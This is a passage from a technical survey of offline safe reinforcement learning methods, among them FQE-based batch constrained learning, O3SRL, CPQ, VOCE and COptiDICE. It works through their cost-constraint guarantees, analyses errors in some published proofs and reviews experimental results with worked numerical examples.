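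No single policy from this run is a good answer. Each one is deterministic, always taking the action that its critic ranks highest, so the mixture has to supply the randomness. Executing the mixture means drawing a policy at random and following it, so the constraint holds on average over draws. An operator who draws once and keeps the policy for a year has a 47.5% chance of running one that costs 20 per episode, twice the budget.

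Le and colleagues suggest that a user who wants a single policy can pick the member with the best FQE estimates. In the example, only the cautious policies are within budget, so choosing one lowers the reward from 4.75 to 0. Larger problems usually have members in between, but the paper's guarantee covers only the mixture. Picking a member by its estimate also risks the optimizer's curse.

### Fitted Q evaluation and its error

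The algorithm trains its critics by repeated regression. It fixes a class F of functions, such as neural networks of a given design, and starts from an arbitrary Q_0 in F. In each round k it computes a target y for every recorded transition (s, a, r, c, s′) and fits Q_k(s, a) to the targets by least squares. Fitted Q iteration, which learns the policy, uses

y = r − λc + γ max_{a′} Q_{k−1}(s′, a′),

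whereas FQE, which evaluates a given policy π, uses

y = c + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)).

After K rounds, fitted Q iteration returns the policy that takes the action with the highest Q_K in each state. FQE returns the average of Q_K(s, π(s)) over the starting states. The maximum in the first formula ranges over all actions, including those missing from the dataset, and nothing prevents their estimates from being too high. The method diverged in later tests.

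For a given policy π, Le and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the error of the FQE estimate is at most

√γ / (1 − γ)^{3/2} × [ √C_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} C_max / √(1 − γ) ].

Here ε is the sampling error of one regression, d measures how badly F can fit the targets, and C_μ is a concentrability coefficient, which is large when the data distribution μ covers other policies poorly. The last term is the remaining effect of the starting guess after K rounds. The number of transitions must be of order C_max⁴/ε², ignoring logarithms and a factor for the complexity of F. Halving ε therefore requires four times as much data, compared with sixteen times in earlier analyses of related methods.

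Unlike the importance weights of the previous section, the factor in front does not grow exponentially with the horizon, but it is still large. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.995/0.001, or about 1,000. Suppose each step costs at most 1, so that C_max = 100, coverage is ideal (C_μ = 1), and F fits every target (d = 0). Holding the first part of the error to 1 then requires ε of about 0.001, which takes at least 5 × 10^17 transitions with the constants from the paper's appendix. Getting the second part below 1 takes about 2,900 rounds of regression. The bound shows which quantities drive the error, but it is too loose to set a safety margin for a real dataset.

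The algorithm uses the same transitions to train and evaluate each policy. The proof treats the critic from the previous round as fixed, although it was learned from the same data.

### What the data must cover

For each number of steps m, let C_μ(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of a state-action pair after m steps and its probability in the data. The maximum is taken over all pairs and all sequences of m policies, including those that switch policy at each step. C_μ is a weighted average of C_μ(m) over all m, and the guarantees assume that it is finite.

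This is a demanding assumption. In the warehouse example, the data never contain the fast crossing of the loading bay, so the ratio for that crossing is infinite and the bound gives no information. Le and colleagues remark that C_μ is finite in any problem with finitely many states, but by their definition this holds only if every state-action pair that some policy can reach has positive probability in the data. C_μ is at most LM if no policy visits any state more than L times as often as the data do and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M. Le and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that evaluating one policy requires less, since only that policy's visits matter. Fitted Q iteration needs the stronger assumption because its greedy policy changes from one regression round to the next. Later theory weakened the requirement.

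The paper illustrates failure with a "combination lock". The states form a row, action R moves one state forward, action L returns to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. If the lock takes 20 consecutive R moves to open and the behaviour policy chooses L half the time, the chance of reaching the end in 20 steps is 2^−20, the same number that made importance sampling fail. FQE avoids the product of weights, but this small probability makes C_μ large, and the amount of data that the bound requires grows in proportion to C_μ.

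The remaining quantity, d, is zero if F is complete, meaning that the Bellman update of any function in F is also in F. Le and colleagues assume this for their main theorem and note that one can't in general estimate d from data. Their remedy is to make F richer, but this may not work, because F must then also contain the update of each added function. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) drops the completeness requirement by weighting the regression. Its error bound depends on the Bellman error or on how well F can represent the true critic, whichever gives the smaller term.

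### The guarantee for the whole loop

With these assumptions, the main theorem bounds the true cost of the returned mixture. As printed, in both the 2019 preprint and the conference version, it states that J_c(π̂) exceeds the budget by at most

2(V + ω)/B + (FQE error), with V = R_max + B C_max,

where R_max bounds the size of the total reward. This can't be the intended result. Since V contains B C_max, the first term is always larger than 2C_max, and no policy can cost more than C_max in the first place.

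The appendix has the right constant. Suppose the mixture's estimated cost is v over budget when the loop stops. At the largest Lagrange multiplier, B, this lowers the mixture's payoff by Bv. Some other policy is within budget, so its payoff at any multiplier is at least its reward. Neither player can gain more than ω by deviating, so Bv is at most the difference between the two policies' rewards plus ω. The lemma in the appendix therefore bounds v by 2(R_max + ω)/B, which does vanish as B grows. The theorem, as stated, has the larger V in place of R_max.

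Even with the correct constant, a tight constraint requires a lot of data and many rounds. The data requirement grows with V⁴, so once B is large, doubling B to halve the permitted violation multiplies the data by up to 16. The number of rounds grows with B². The guarantee on reward multiplies the critics' errors by (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about 14 million for γ = 0.99 and B = 10.

### Two simulated tests

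The first experiment uses FrozenLake, an eight-by-eight grid in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Falling costs 1 and ends the episode. The cost budget was 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's cost, and the dataset contained 5,000 trajectories. In the main text, the behaviour policy is a shortest-path policy with some random moves, but in the appendix it acts at random 95% of the time. A nearly random policy would cover such a small grid far better than one that mostly follows the shortest path.

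The gap shrank quickly, and the mixture stayed within budget throughout. It reached the goal about as reliably as a policy trained online with no constraint. This is an easy case for a constrained method, because an agent that falls into a hole also fails to reach the goal, so pursuing reward mostly keeps the agent safe too. The theory alone does not guarantee that the mixture will stay within budget. With B = 30 and rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma allows a violation of 0.067, two-thirds of the budget, even if every estimate is perfect.

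CarRacing is a harder task, in which the policy sees raw images of 96 by 96 pixels and chooses among 12 combinations of steering, gas and brake. Two constraints limit how often the car brakes and how far it is from the centre of the lane, each set at 75% of the level of an online policy that ignored both. Fast driving conflicts with both constraints. The data held about 94,000 transitions, from about 1,500 trajectories according to Le and colleagues' preprint and about 5,000 according to the conference version.

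The mixture violated the braking constraint for the first several rounds, then satisfied both constraints with a main objective value close to that of the unconstrained online policy. The researchers also ran two standard offline algorithms with fixed multipliers, using a grid of values. Only about 10% of the resulting policies met both constraints, and none from one of the algorithms did.

A separate test compared FQE with per-decision importance sampling and with the plain and weighted doubly robust estimators. In each domain, the researchers took one policy and estimated its constraint cost from random subsets of the data, with 30 trials per subset size. FQE did about as well as the doubly robust methods on FrozenLake and was much more accurate than all the other estimators on CarRacing. The evaluated policy in CarRacing is deterministic and recorded episodes last up to 469 steps, so importance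 sampling typically estimated the constraint cost as 0, as in the 20-step example. Adding some randomness to the policy helped little.

The doubly robust estimators failed because they relied on a learned model of the car's dynamics, which predicted poorly more than a few steps ahead. Le and colleagues mention that FQE could be used as the critic inside a doubly robust estimator, but they did not test this. The comparison therefore shows only that FQE beat estimators with a poor dynamics model on one policy, not that it beats doubly robust estimation in general.

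### The same game without an evaluator

Each round of the 2019 loop learns two policies and, with a single constraint, runs FQE four times. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues argue that this is slow and lets evaluation errors build up across rounds. Their method, O3SRL, keeps the game formulation but learns one policy per round and has no separate policy evaluation step.

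To do so, it restricts the price to K fixed values between 0 and a cap. The 2019 update needs J_c(π_t) because that number determines the payoff at every possible price. O3SRL instead treats the K prices as the arms of a slot machine and chooses among them with EXP3, a standard algorithm for such bandit problems. EXP3 needs only the payoff at the price actually played, which is the policy's value V_t under the reward r − λ(c − (1 − γ)b). It multiplies the probability of that price by

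exp(−ηV_t / P(λ)),

where P(λ) was the probability of choosing it. A price at which the policy still earns a high payoff thus becomes less likely. Dividing by P(λ) makes up for the fact that rarely chosen prices receive few updates.

Chemingui and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average policy and price are within

O( ε_RL(n) + √(K/T) + 1/K )

of equilibrium, where ε_RL(n) is the error of the offline learner with n transitions. With the best choice of K, the part that depends on T shrinks as T^(−1/3), somewhat slower than the T^(−1/2) available with continuous prices. The proof assumes, however, that the learner returns an unbiased estimate of its policy's value. Producing such an estimate from recorded data is the off-policy evaluation problem again, so the difficulty has moved into an assumption about the learner.

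The experimental version departs further from the theory. It makes only 10 gradient updates between changes to the Lagrange multipliers, and it returns the last policy instead of the average because storing every policy would take too much memory. In the one-step example, a learner that solved each round exactly would end on a policy that is either always bold or always cautious.

O3SRL was the only one of nine methods to keep its average cost within a budget of 5 on all eight simulated tasks, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs down a corridor or follows a circle. The next best method did so on six. On seven further tasks with a budget of 10, O3SRL met the limit on six. The comparison did not include the 2019 algorithm.

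Each average covers three training runs. For the drone in the corridor, the mean cost was 0.68 of the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs can't be negative, two of the runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the budget.

Performance also depends on settings that a developer would have to choose in advance. Capping the multiplier can change the problem, although Chemingui and colleagues argue that it doesn't. In the one-step example, any cap below 0.5 makes the bold action best in every round. In their tests, lowering the cap from 5 to 2 put five of the eight tasks over budget, one of them by a factor of 13. With 100 gradient updates between multiplier changes instead of 10, the drone's cost rose to between three and five times the budget on both of its tasks. Chemingui and colleagues chose five multiplier values because these gave the best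 balance of reward and cost when they ran the policies in the simulator. Their objection to tuning a fixed multiplier, that it takes trial runs, applies to these choices too. O3SRL never estimates J_c(π), so a developer who wants to know the final policy's cost before deployment still needs an evaluator such as FQE.

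## 2021–2022: Cost critics that overestimate unfamiliar actions

The algorithm of Le and colleagues has no protection against actions missing from the data. By 2021, the standard defence in offline methods without a cost limit was to keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. The obvious next step was to add a cost critic to one of these methods.

### When staying close to the data breaks the budget

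Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the obvious combination as

maximize E[Q_r(s, a)] subject to E[Q_c(s, a)] ≤ b and D(π, β) ≤ ξ.

The averages are taken over recorded states and π's actions, β is the behaviour policy, D measures the difference between two policies, and ξ is a small number. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier. Two such methods served as baselines. BCQ-Lagrangian extends BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed to address extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model of the recorded actions and allows only small changes to the model's samples. BEAR-Lagrangian extends BEAR, which penalizes the distance between the policy's action distribution and the recorded one.

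When the data mix safe and unsafe behaviour, the two constraints can be incompatible. Suppose that in some state, half the records show a cautious action with cost 0, half show a bold action with cost 20, and the budget is 5. The policy may then choose the bold action at most a quarter of the time. But if D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and ξ is 0.05, the policy must choose the bold action at least 34% of the time, at an expected cost of 6.8 or more. No policy satisfies both constraints, even though half the records show the required behaviour. Deleting the bold records would solve this, but it would also remove the transitions with the highest reward. Xu and colleagues want a policy that can stitch together pieces of safe and unsafe trajectories.

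Their argument applies most strongly to penalties on probabilities. BCQ requires only that each chosen action resemble a recorded one, so it could choose the cautious action every time. BCQ-Lagrangian did outperform BEAR-Lagrangian in their experiments, although its learning curves also zigzagged. In BEAR-Lagrangian, the two multipliers took turns rising, each in response to its own violated constraint, until the reward had little influence on the policy. *OSIL* (2026), a method for learning safe behaviour by imitation, still uses this combination. It trains its policy on a behaviour-cloning term plus a cost-critic term, with a fixed weight between them.

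### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues' own method, CPQ, drops the closeness constraint and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It repeats three steps throughout training.

1. Raise the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. The cost critic minimizes E[(Q_c(s, a) − y)²] − α E[Q_c(s, ã)], where y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′) is the usual Bellman target and ã is an action that π proposes in a recorded state and that a detector flags as out-of-distribution. The first term fits the data, and the second pushes up the cost of flagged actions.
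2. Train the reward critic towards r + γ E[ 1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ b) Q_r(s′, a′) ]. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a next action with predicted cost above the budget contributes no future reward.
3. Improve the policy by maximizing E[ 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ b) Q_r(s, a) ].

Zero is a pessimistic value only under the paper's assumption that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a forbidden action valued at 0 would rank above a permitted one valued at −5.

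The detector is a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the dataset beforehand. An encoder turns a state and an action into a normal distribution over a short code z, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the state and a sample of z. The training objective favours accurate reconstruction and penalizes the KL divergence between the code distribution and a standard normal distribution. CPQ flags an action if this divergence is at least a threshold d. The test is a heuristic because training shapes the encoder's output only for recorded actions, so its output for any other action is an extrapolation. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later used the same kind of autoencoder to model the safety constraint.

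The weight α grows automatically until the average predicted cost of flagged actions reaches 1.5b. In the warehouse example, with a budget of 10, the estimate for the fast crossing would rise from 0 to about 15. This is still below the true cost of 20, but it exceeds the budget, so the action fails the test. However, the adjustment controls only the average. If half the flagged actions had a predicted cost of 25 and the other half 5, the average would also be 15, and the second half would pass.

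The raised values thus work as labels but are poor estimates of cost. In preliminary experiments, Xu and colleagues found that the usual Lagrangian objective, Q_r − λQ_c, did not work well with the distorted critic. They therefore used the filter in steps 2 and 3, which checks only whether a predicted cost is above or below b.

### A limit in every state

The original constraint sets a limit b on the cost averaged over starting states and the policy's random choices. CPQ's filter applies the same limit to the predicted future cost of each action in each state. If the predictions are right, a policy that takes only actions that pass the filter also satisfies the original constraint, because costs that are each at most b also average at most b.

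A policy can satisfy the cost constraint and still fail the filter. In the earlier one-step problem with a budget of 10, the best policy chooses the cautious and the bold action with equal probability. The filter removes the bold action (reward 10, cost 20), so the expected reward falls from 5 to 0. Discounting makes the filter stricter still. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 12 at step 100 adds only 4.4 to J_c(π), but just before that step the predicted future cost is about 12, which exceeds the budget, so the filter removes the action.

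Rare states cause a more awkward problem. Suppose 1% of episodes pass through a state where every action leads to a cost of at least 50. This may add only 0.5 to the average cost, but every action in that state fails the filter. The objective in step 3 is then zero whatever the policy does, so training doesn't teach the policy which action has the lowest cost. The filter usually lowers reward to improve safety, but in such states it may also make the policy less safe.

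### How much inflation is enough

Xu and colleagues work out the required α for finitely many states and actions with exact regression. Let ν(a | s) be the distribution of flagged actions. For a single entry of the table, the objective in step 1 is β(a | s)(Q − y)² − αν(a | s)Q. Setting its derivative to zero gives the update

Q_{k+1} = c + γPQ_k + (α/2)(ν/β),

where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π. The true cost satisfies Q_c = c + γPQ_c. If Q̂_c is the fixed point of the update, subtracting one equation from the other gives

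Q̂_c − Q_c = γP(Q̂_c − Q_c) + (α/2)(ν/β),

and therefore

Q̂_c = Q_c + (α/2)(I − γP)^−1 (ν/β).

The derivation mirrors one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). That paper's method, CQL, lowers predicted rewards instead of raising predicted costs.

The paper defines an action as out-of-distribution if β/ν ≤ ε, so ν/β is at least 1/ε for such actions. The remaining step is to choose α so that Q̂_c ≥ b for all of them, and the published proof makes an error here. It moves I − γP to the other side of the inequality on the grounds that the matrix has only non-negative entries. That is false in general, because the off-diagonal entries are −γ times a probability. For example, if an action leads with certainty to a different state-action pair and γ = 0.9, its row contains a 1 and a −0.9.

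The inverse is the matrix without negative entries, since

(I − γP)^−1 = I + γP + γ²P² + …

This is enough to repair the proof. Every term after I can only add to the inflation, so the inflation of an out-of-distribution action is at least (α/2)(1/ε). The action's predicted cost therefore reaches b if

α ≥ 2ε · max(b − Q_c),

with the maximum taken over out-of-distribution pairs (if it is negative, α = 0 will do). Costs are never negative, so α = 2εb always suffices, even for a developer who knows nothing about Q_c. With b = 30 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.6.

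### Where the inflation goes

The later terms of the series also inflate the predicted costs of well-recorded actions that lead to actions with inflated costs. Suppose the warehouse policy crosses the bay fast 80% of the time, with a predicted cost of 15, and slowly otherwise, with a cost of 1. The predicted cost at the bay averages 12.2, so driving forward through the doorway has a predicted cost of 1 + 0.9 × 12.2 = 12.0, and driving forward through the corridor has a predicted cost of 11.8. Both exceed a budget of 10, even though the data contain many examples of each.

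That verdict is correct as long as the policy crosses fast, and it can be reversed. Step 3 moves the policy towards the slow crossing, and the two estimates fall to 1.9 and 2.7. But if the detector wrongly flags the slow crossing as well, no permitted action remains in the bay, and the whole route looks unsafe. Xu and colleagues observe that a neural network also spreads inflated cost estimates to familiar actions that resemble flagged ones.

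Kumar and colleagues limit unwanted pessimism by adding a second term that raises the estimated values of recorded actions. The penalty on a state's average value is then proportional to E_π[π/β − 1], which is zero when the policy matches the data. With this term, their bound holds for the policy's average value in each state but no longer for each action. This would not be enough for CPQ's filter, which tests individual actions.

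The theorem also makes a support assumption, that β gives a positive probability to every action ν can produce. In the warehouse, β gives crossing fast zero probability. The squared-error term for that entry then has weight zero, so the entry can rise without limit and the objective has no minimum. The theorem therefore covers rarely recorded actions but not unrecorded ones, which motivated the method. Because the paper defines β by counting records, β is also zero for almost every exact value of a continuous action such as a motor torque. In practice, the automatic adjustment of α stops the estimates from being pushed up indefinitely, and the smoothness of the network links its estimates for unrecorded actions to those for recorded ones.

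The analysis omits sampling error. If ten records of a familiar action happen to show low costs, the detector has no basis for flagging it, and nothing raises its estimated cost. Kumar and colleagues' bound includes this error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A second theorem by Xu and colleagues states that the final policy's cost is at most b, but the proof bounds only the predicted cost, which the filter keeps below b by construction, at least where some action passes the filter. The theorem's bound on lost reward includes a factor of 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about 4 million for γ = 0.99.

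### Three robots with a torque limit

Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Each step's cost is the torque applied to the joints, a stand-in for motor wear, and the discounted total must not exceed 30. Each dataset holds 2 million transitions. Half come from a safe policy trained online under that limit, and half from a policy trained for reward alone, which exceeds it.

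CPQ kept its cost within the limit and earned more reward than either Lagrangian baseline. The 2019 batch method, which the researchers had to adapt to continuous actions, diverged on all three robots. They attribute this to errors on out-of-distribution actions. CPQ's cost sometimes ended well below the limit because the detector had flagged familiar actions as out-of-distribution. When the researchers changed the limit, CPQ adjusted to it, which cloning the safe half of the data can't do.

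This is a fairly easy test for a cost critic. Torque depends only on the action, so a network can extrapolate it more easily than collision risk, which also depends on where the robot is. Half the data also come from a policy trained to respect the same limit. The detector's threshold d, which Xu and colleagues describe as the only setting that needs tuning, is hard to choose without trial runs.

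### Pessimism with a price instead of a filter

Other methods are pessimistic about cost without cutting actions off at a threshold. Lee and colleagues constrain an upper bound on cost computed from reweighted data. In *VOCE*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that methods with conservative critics cut trajectories short once they exceed the constraint, making high-reward policies hard to find. They instead adapt an online algorithm from *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022).

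VOCE first computes an improved distribution of actions q in each state and then trains the policy to imitate it. The distribution maximizes predicted reward subject to the cost limit and a limit on its KL divergence from the current policy. It has the closed form

q(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp[ (Q_r(s, a) − λQ_c(s, a)) / η ],

where λ is the price of cost and η the multiplier for the divergence limit. A convex minimization over λ and η gives both values. The reward critic is pushed down on unfamiliar actions and the cost critic up, much as in CQL and CPQ.

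If a policy initially chooses evenly between the cautious and the bold action from the one-step problem, with λ = 0.3 and η = 4, the bold action's exponent is (10 − 6)/4 = 1 and its probability rises to 73%. If inflation doubles its predicted cost to 40, the exponent becomes −0.5 and the probability falls to 38%. The more the critic inflates an unfamiliar action's cost, the less likely the policy is to choose it. Xu and colleagues had tried a simpler version of this use of a distorted critic and abandoned it. Inflated costs also enter the calculation of λ, so the policy may give up reward to avoid costs that do not exist.

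Guan and colleagues do account for sampling error. They prove that the predicted cost is an upper bound if the weight on the upward push is large enough, and the required weight is smaller for actions with more records. But their theorem relies on the same support assumption as CPQ's. They report competitive rewards and better safety than earlier methods on four simulated navigation tasks, using datasets they collected themselves.

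### Taking the highest of several predictions

A developer can also train several cost critics from different random starting points and use the highest prediction. The predictions should differ most where data are thin, so the maximum adds the largest margin where it is most needed. If four critics have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, the maximum is on average about 2.1 too high. If their errors are identical, the maximum adds no margin. In the warehouse, four tables that all start at zero would all predict zero cost for the fast crossing.

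Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, used four cost critics to steer a trained policy away from actions whose predicted cost exceeded the remaining budget. A cautious critic should predict at least the immediate cost plus the discounted lowest predicted cost among the next candidate actions. The researchers measured how often the average of the four critics met this condition, and how often their maximum did.

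| Task | Condition met: average | Condition met: maximum | Mean shortfall: average | Mean shortfall: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room (grid) | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| Half-cheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

Taking the maximum helped on three tasks and hurt slightly on two. It can hurt because it raises the predictions for both the present and next states, and the condition compares the two. Meeting the condition also would not prove that the predictions exceed the true cost, since the warehouse estimates satisfied the Bellman equation exactly and were still wrong.

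The setting is also not offline, because each training cycle collects 1,500 new steps in every training environment. The critics stay fixed only after training, so their predictions could first be corrected using the results of the actions tried. Even methods that explore have trouble estimating costs. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, name biased estimates of cumulative cost as one cause of constraint violations.

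*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) found only slightly more violations in offline tests when it stopped training its cost critic after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps. This suggests that the critic's quality matters little, but the result only covers undertraining. A critic with no data on an action is a different problem, because further training on the same records can't correct it.

### Safety from pessimism alone

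Pessimism can keep a policy safe even when the data contain no cost labels. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true reward with zero, random values or its negative, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data. In one hopper dataset, the recorded episodes lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000 before the robot fell. Behaviour cloning lasted 541 steps. ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, lasted 808 steps with the true reward, 1,000 with zero reward and 998 with the negated reward.

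Their explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves an implicit constrained problem. The cost is 1 for any state-action pair outside the data and 0 for any pair inside, and the budget is zero. The policy learns to avoid actions that would later take it out of the data, even if those actions are in the data. Behaviour cloning doesn't account for where actions lead. If an operator stopped some recorded episodes just before an accident, cloning may imitate the actions that led up to it, while the pessimistic algorithm avoids them because the data end there.

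Li and colleagues prove that such a policy visits only safe states, with high probability, if the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can remain within the data. The first condition is easy to break by accident. In the hopper experiments, they had to delete the final transition of each fall. A fallen robot stays fallen, so with those transitions included, the policy could have stayed within the data by falling over.

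The algorithm also needs the right kind of pessimism. The proof covers ATAC and several other algorithms, but Li and colleagues do not list CQL among them. On a walker dataset whose episodes averaged 840 steps, ATAC with zero reward again reached 1,000 steps, while CQL reached 105. CQL managed only 130 steps even with the true reward once the final transitions were removed, so the wrong reward was not the main cause. Li and colleagues suspect unstable training.

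To test safety directly, Li and colleagues took 16 navigation datasets with cost labels, deleted every transition with a positive cost, and ran ATAC and a similar algorithm on the rest. On the eight tasks with a simple point robot, ATAC kept its average cost within the limit on five. The best specialized method for each task, which used all the data and knew the limit, did so on four. ATAC's worst result was 4.45 times the limit, on a task that involves driving in a circle. Deleting transitions may leave gaps that no policy can avoid, which would break the second condition, although Li and colleagues say only that these datasets seem hard for every method. They also trained with four degrees of pessimism and reported the best result in the simulator, which a developer with only offline data could not do.

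The deletion method suits costs that a policy can avoid entirely. In Xu and colleagues' torque tasks, almost every step has a positive cost, so deletion would leave almost no data.

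## 2022: Optimizing visitation frequencies against an upper bound on cost

A pessimistic cost critic still has to predict the cost of any action the policy selects, even if the dataset doesn't contain it. COptiDICE (Lee et al., 2022) avoids these predictions by optimizing an occupancy measure instead of a policy, and represents that measure with a weight on each recorded transition.

### A weight for every record

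The starting point is the linear program for a known CMDP, whose variable is the occupancy measure d(s, a). With μ for the data distribution and p₀ for the distribution of starting states, Lee and colleagues' version is

maximize Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − α D_f(d‖μ)

subject to Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)b and, for every state s′,

Σ_a d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) Pr(s′ | s, a).

The last condition, called Bellman flow, requires the visits to each state to match the arrivals there. Any non-negative d that satisfies it is the occupancy measure of some policy. Lee and colleagues added the penalty D_f(d‖μ) to keep the solution close to the data. It is the average of f(d/μ) over the data, where f is a strictly convex function with f(1) = 0.

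The flow condition contains the unknown transition probabilities, but the Lagrangian turns them into something the data can estimate. Give each state's flow condition a multiplier ν(s) and the cost limit a multiplier λ, and collect everything that multiplies d(s, a):

e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).

If we read ν(s) as the value of a state, e is the advantage of an action under the priced reward r − λc. Now write d = wμ, where w is the density ratio. Sums over d become averages over the data:

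L = E_μ[ w e − α f(w) ] + (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀)] + λ(1 − γ)b.

The algorithm maximizes L over w ≥ 0 and minimizes it over ν and λ. The maximization splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. With f(x) = ½(x − 1)², the derivative e − α(w − 1) is zero at w = 1 + e/α, and a frequency can't be negative, so

w = max(0, 1 + e/α).

In the earlier example, the cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, the bold action has reward 10 and cost 20, and the budget is 10. If 80% of the records show the bold action, the behaviour policy has an expected cost of 16. With α = 4, the solution is λ = 0.875 and ν = −6. The bold action's advantage is 10 − 17.5 + 6 = −1.5, so its weight is 1 − 1.5/4 = 0.625. The cautious action's advantage is 6, so its weight is 1 + 6/4 = 2.5. Multiplying these weights by the recorded frequencies gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 for the bold action and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 for the cautious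 one, so the optimized policy chooses each action half the time. Without the penalty, no fixed λ could single out this policy, but with it λ = 0.875 does, because f is strictly convex.

Each record gets one ratio instead of a product of ratios over the episode, and the calculation doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities. It doesn't use the next action either, because ν depends only on the next state. An unrecorded action, such as the fast crossing in the warehouse, gets no weight. Lee and colleagues note that when the data don't cover every state and action, their method solves a reduced problem that contains only the recorded ones.

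### One convex problem, until a neural network enters

Substituting the formula for w leaves only λ and ν to find. For any fixed w, L is linear in both, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the problem is a single convex minimization. A constrained actor-critic method instead trains a policy, critics and a multiplier together, and each one's target changes as the others do. The slope of L in λ is (1 − γ)b − E_μ[wc], the remaining cost budget estimated from the reweighted data, so the minimization also produces the cost estimate it needs.

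In large problems a neural network has to represent ν. The objective is still convex in the values of ν but not in the network's parameters, so training is no longer guaranteed to find the minimum. Sampling also adds a bias, because each record contains only one next state. Suppose an action's true advantage is 0, but the estimate from a single record is +8 or −8 with equal probability, depending on the next state. With α = 4, the correct weight is 1, but the weights computed from single records are 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The bias disappears if transitions are deterministic, as in many simulated robot tasks.

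Methods of this family performed poorly on large continuous tasks. Their successors did better by using semi-gradient updates, which treat ν(s′) as a fixed target, but this change introduced a more serious problem. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo et al., 2025) proves that it alters the meaning of w. In the version the paper analyses, w becomes π(a | s)/β(a | s), which compares only the choice of action within a state and omits how much more often the new policy reaches that state.

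Suppose 10% of recorded episodes take a shortcut that leads to a state with cost 10, and the new policy always takes it, so its true cost is 10 per episode. Both policies act alike in the costly state, so the ratio of their action probabilities there is 1, and the estimated cost is 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1. The full density ratio in that state is 10, which gives the correct estimate of 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10. Kim and colleagues solve a second convex problem to recover the missing part of the ratio. On three simulated robots, this reduced the typical error in estimated return from 88–112 to 9–26. Their constrained algorithm, CORSDICE, kept its average cost within budget on all 38 tasks of a shared benchmark.

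### Letting an adversary reweight the records

Even with a correct density ratio, E_μ[wc] is estimated from a finite dataset, so a policy whose estimated cost is at the limit may exceed it in practice. Lee and colleagues therefore constrain an upper bound on the cost. They compute it by reweighting the recorded samples x = (s₀, s, a, s′) with the distribution q that maximizes E_q[wc]. The KL divergence of q from the data may not exceed a radius ε, and the reweighted visits must still satisfy Bellman flow.

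This problem, too, has a closed-form inner solution. Let κ be the multiplier for the radius and χ(s) the multipliers for the flow condition, and define

g(x) = w(s, a)[ c(s, a) + γχ(s′) − χ(s) ] + (1 − γ)χ(s₀).

Setting the derivative with respect to q(x) to zero gives q(x) ∝ μ(x) exp(g(x)/κ), so samples that raise the cost gain weight exponentially. Substituting this back gives

upper bound = min over κ ≥ 0 and χ of κ log E_μ[ exp(g(x)/κ) ] + κε.

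COptiDICE raises λ when this bound, rather than the plain estimate, exceeds the budget.

For a one-step example, take 100 records with w = 1, of which 10 have a cost of 90 and the rest have a cost of 0. The plain estimate is 9, within a budget of 10. With ε = 0.01, the adversary can multiply the weight of each costly record by 1.45 and that of the others by 0.95. This raises the costly records' share of the total weight from 10% to 14.5%, which gives a bound of about 13. With ε = 0.001, the bound is only 10.2.

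The neural version estimates the average inside the logarithm from batches of about a thousand samples. Because the logarithm is concave, the estimated bound on cost is too low on average for given multipliers. An error in this direction is unsafe, but large batches keep it small.

### A confidence interval or a safety margin

*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) had used a similar adversary to compute confidence intervals for a given policy. It set the radius to ξ/n, where n is the number of records and ξ is a quantile of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, 3.84 for 95% confidence. With the 100 records above, the radius is 0.038 and the upper limit is about 17. Dai and colleagues prove that the interval contains the true value with the stated probability as n tends to infinity, assuming that the records are independent and the features are rich enough to represent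 the policy's critic.

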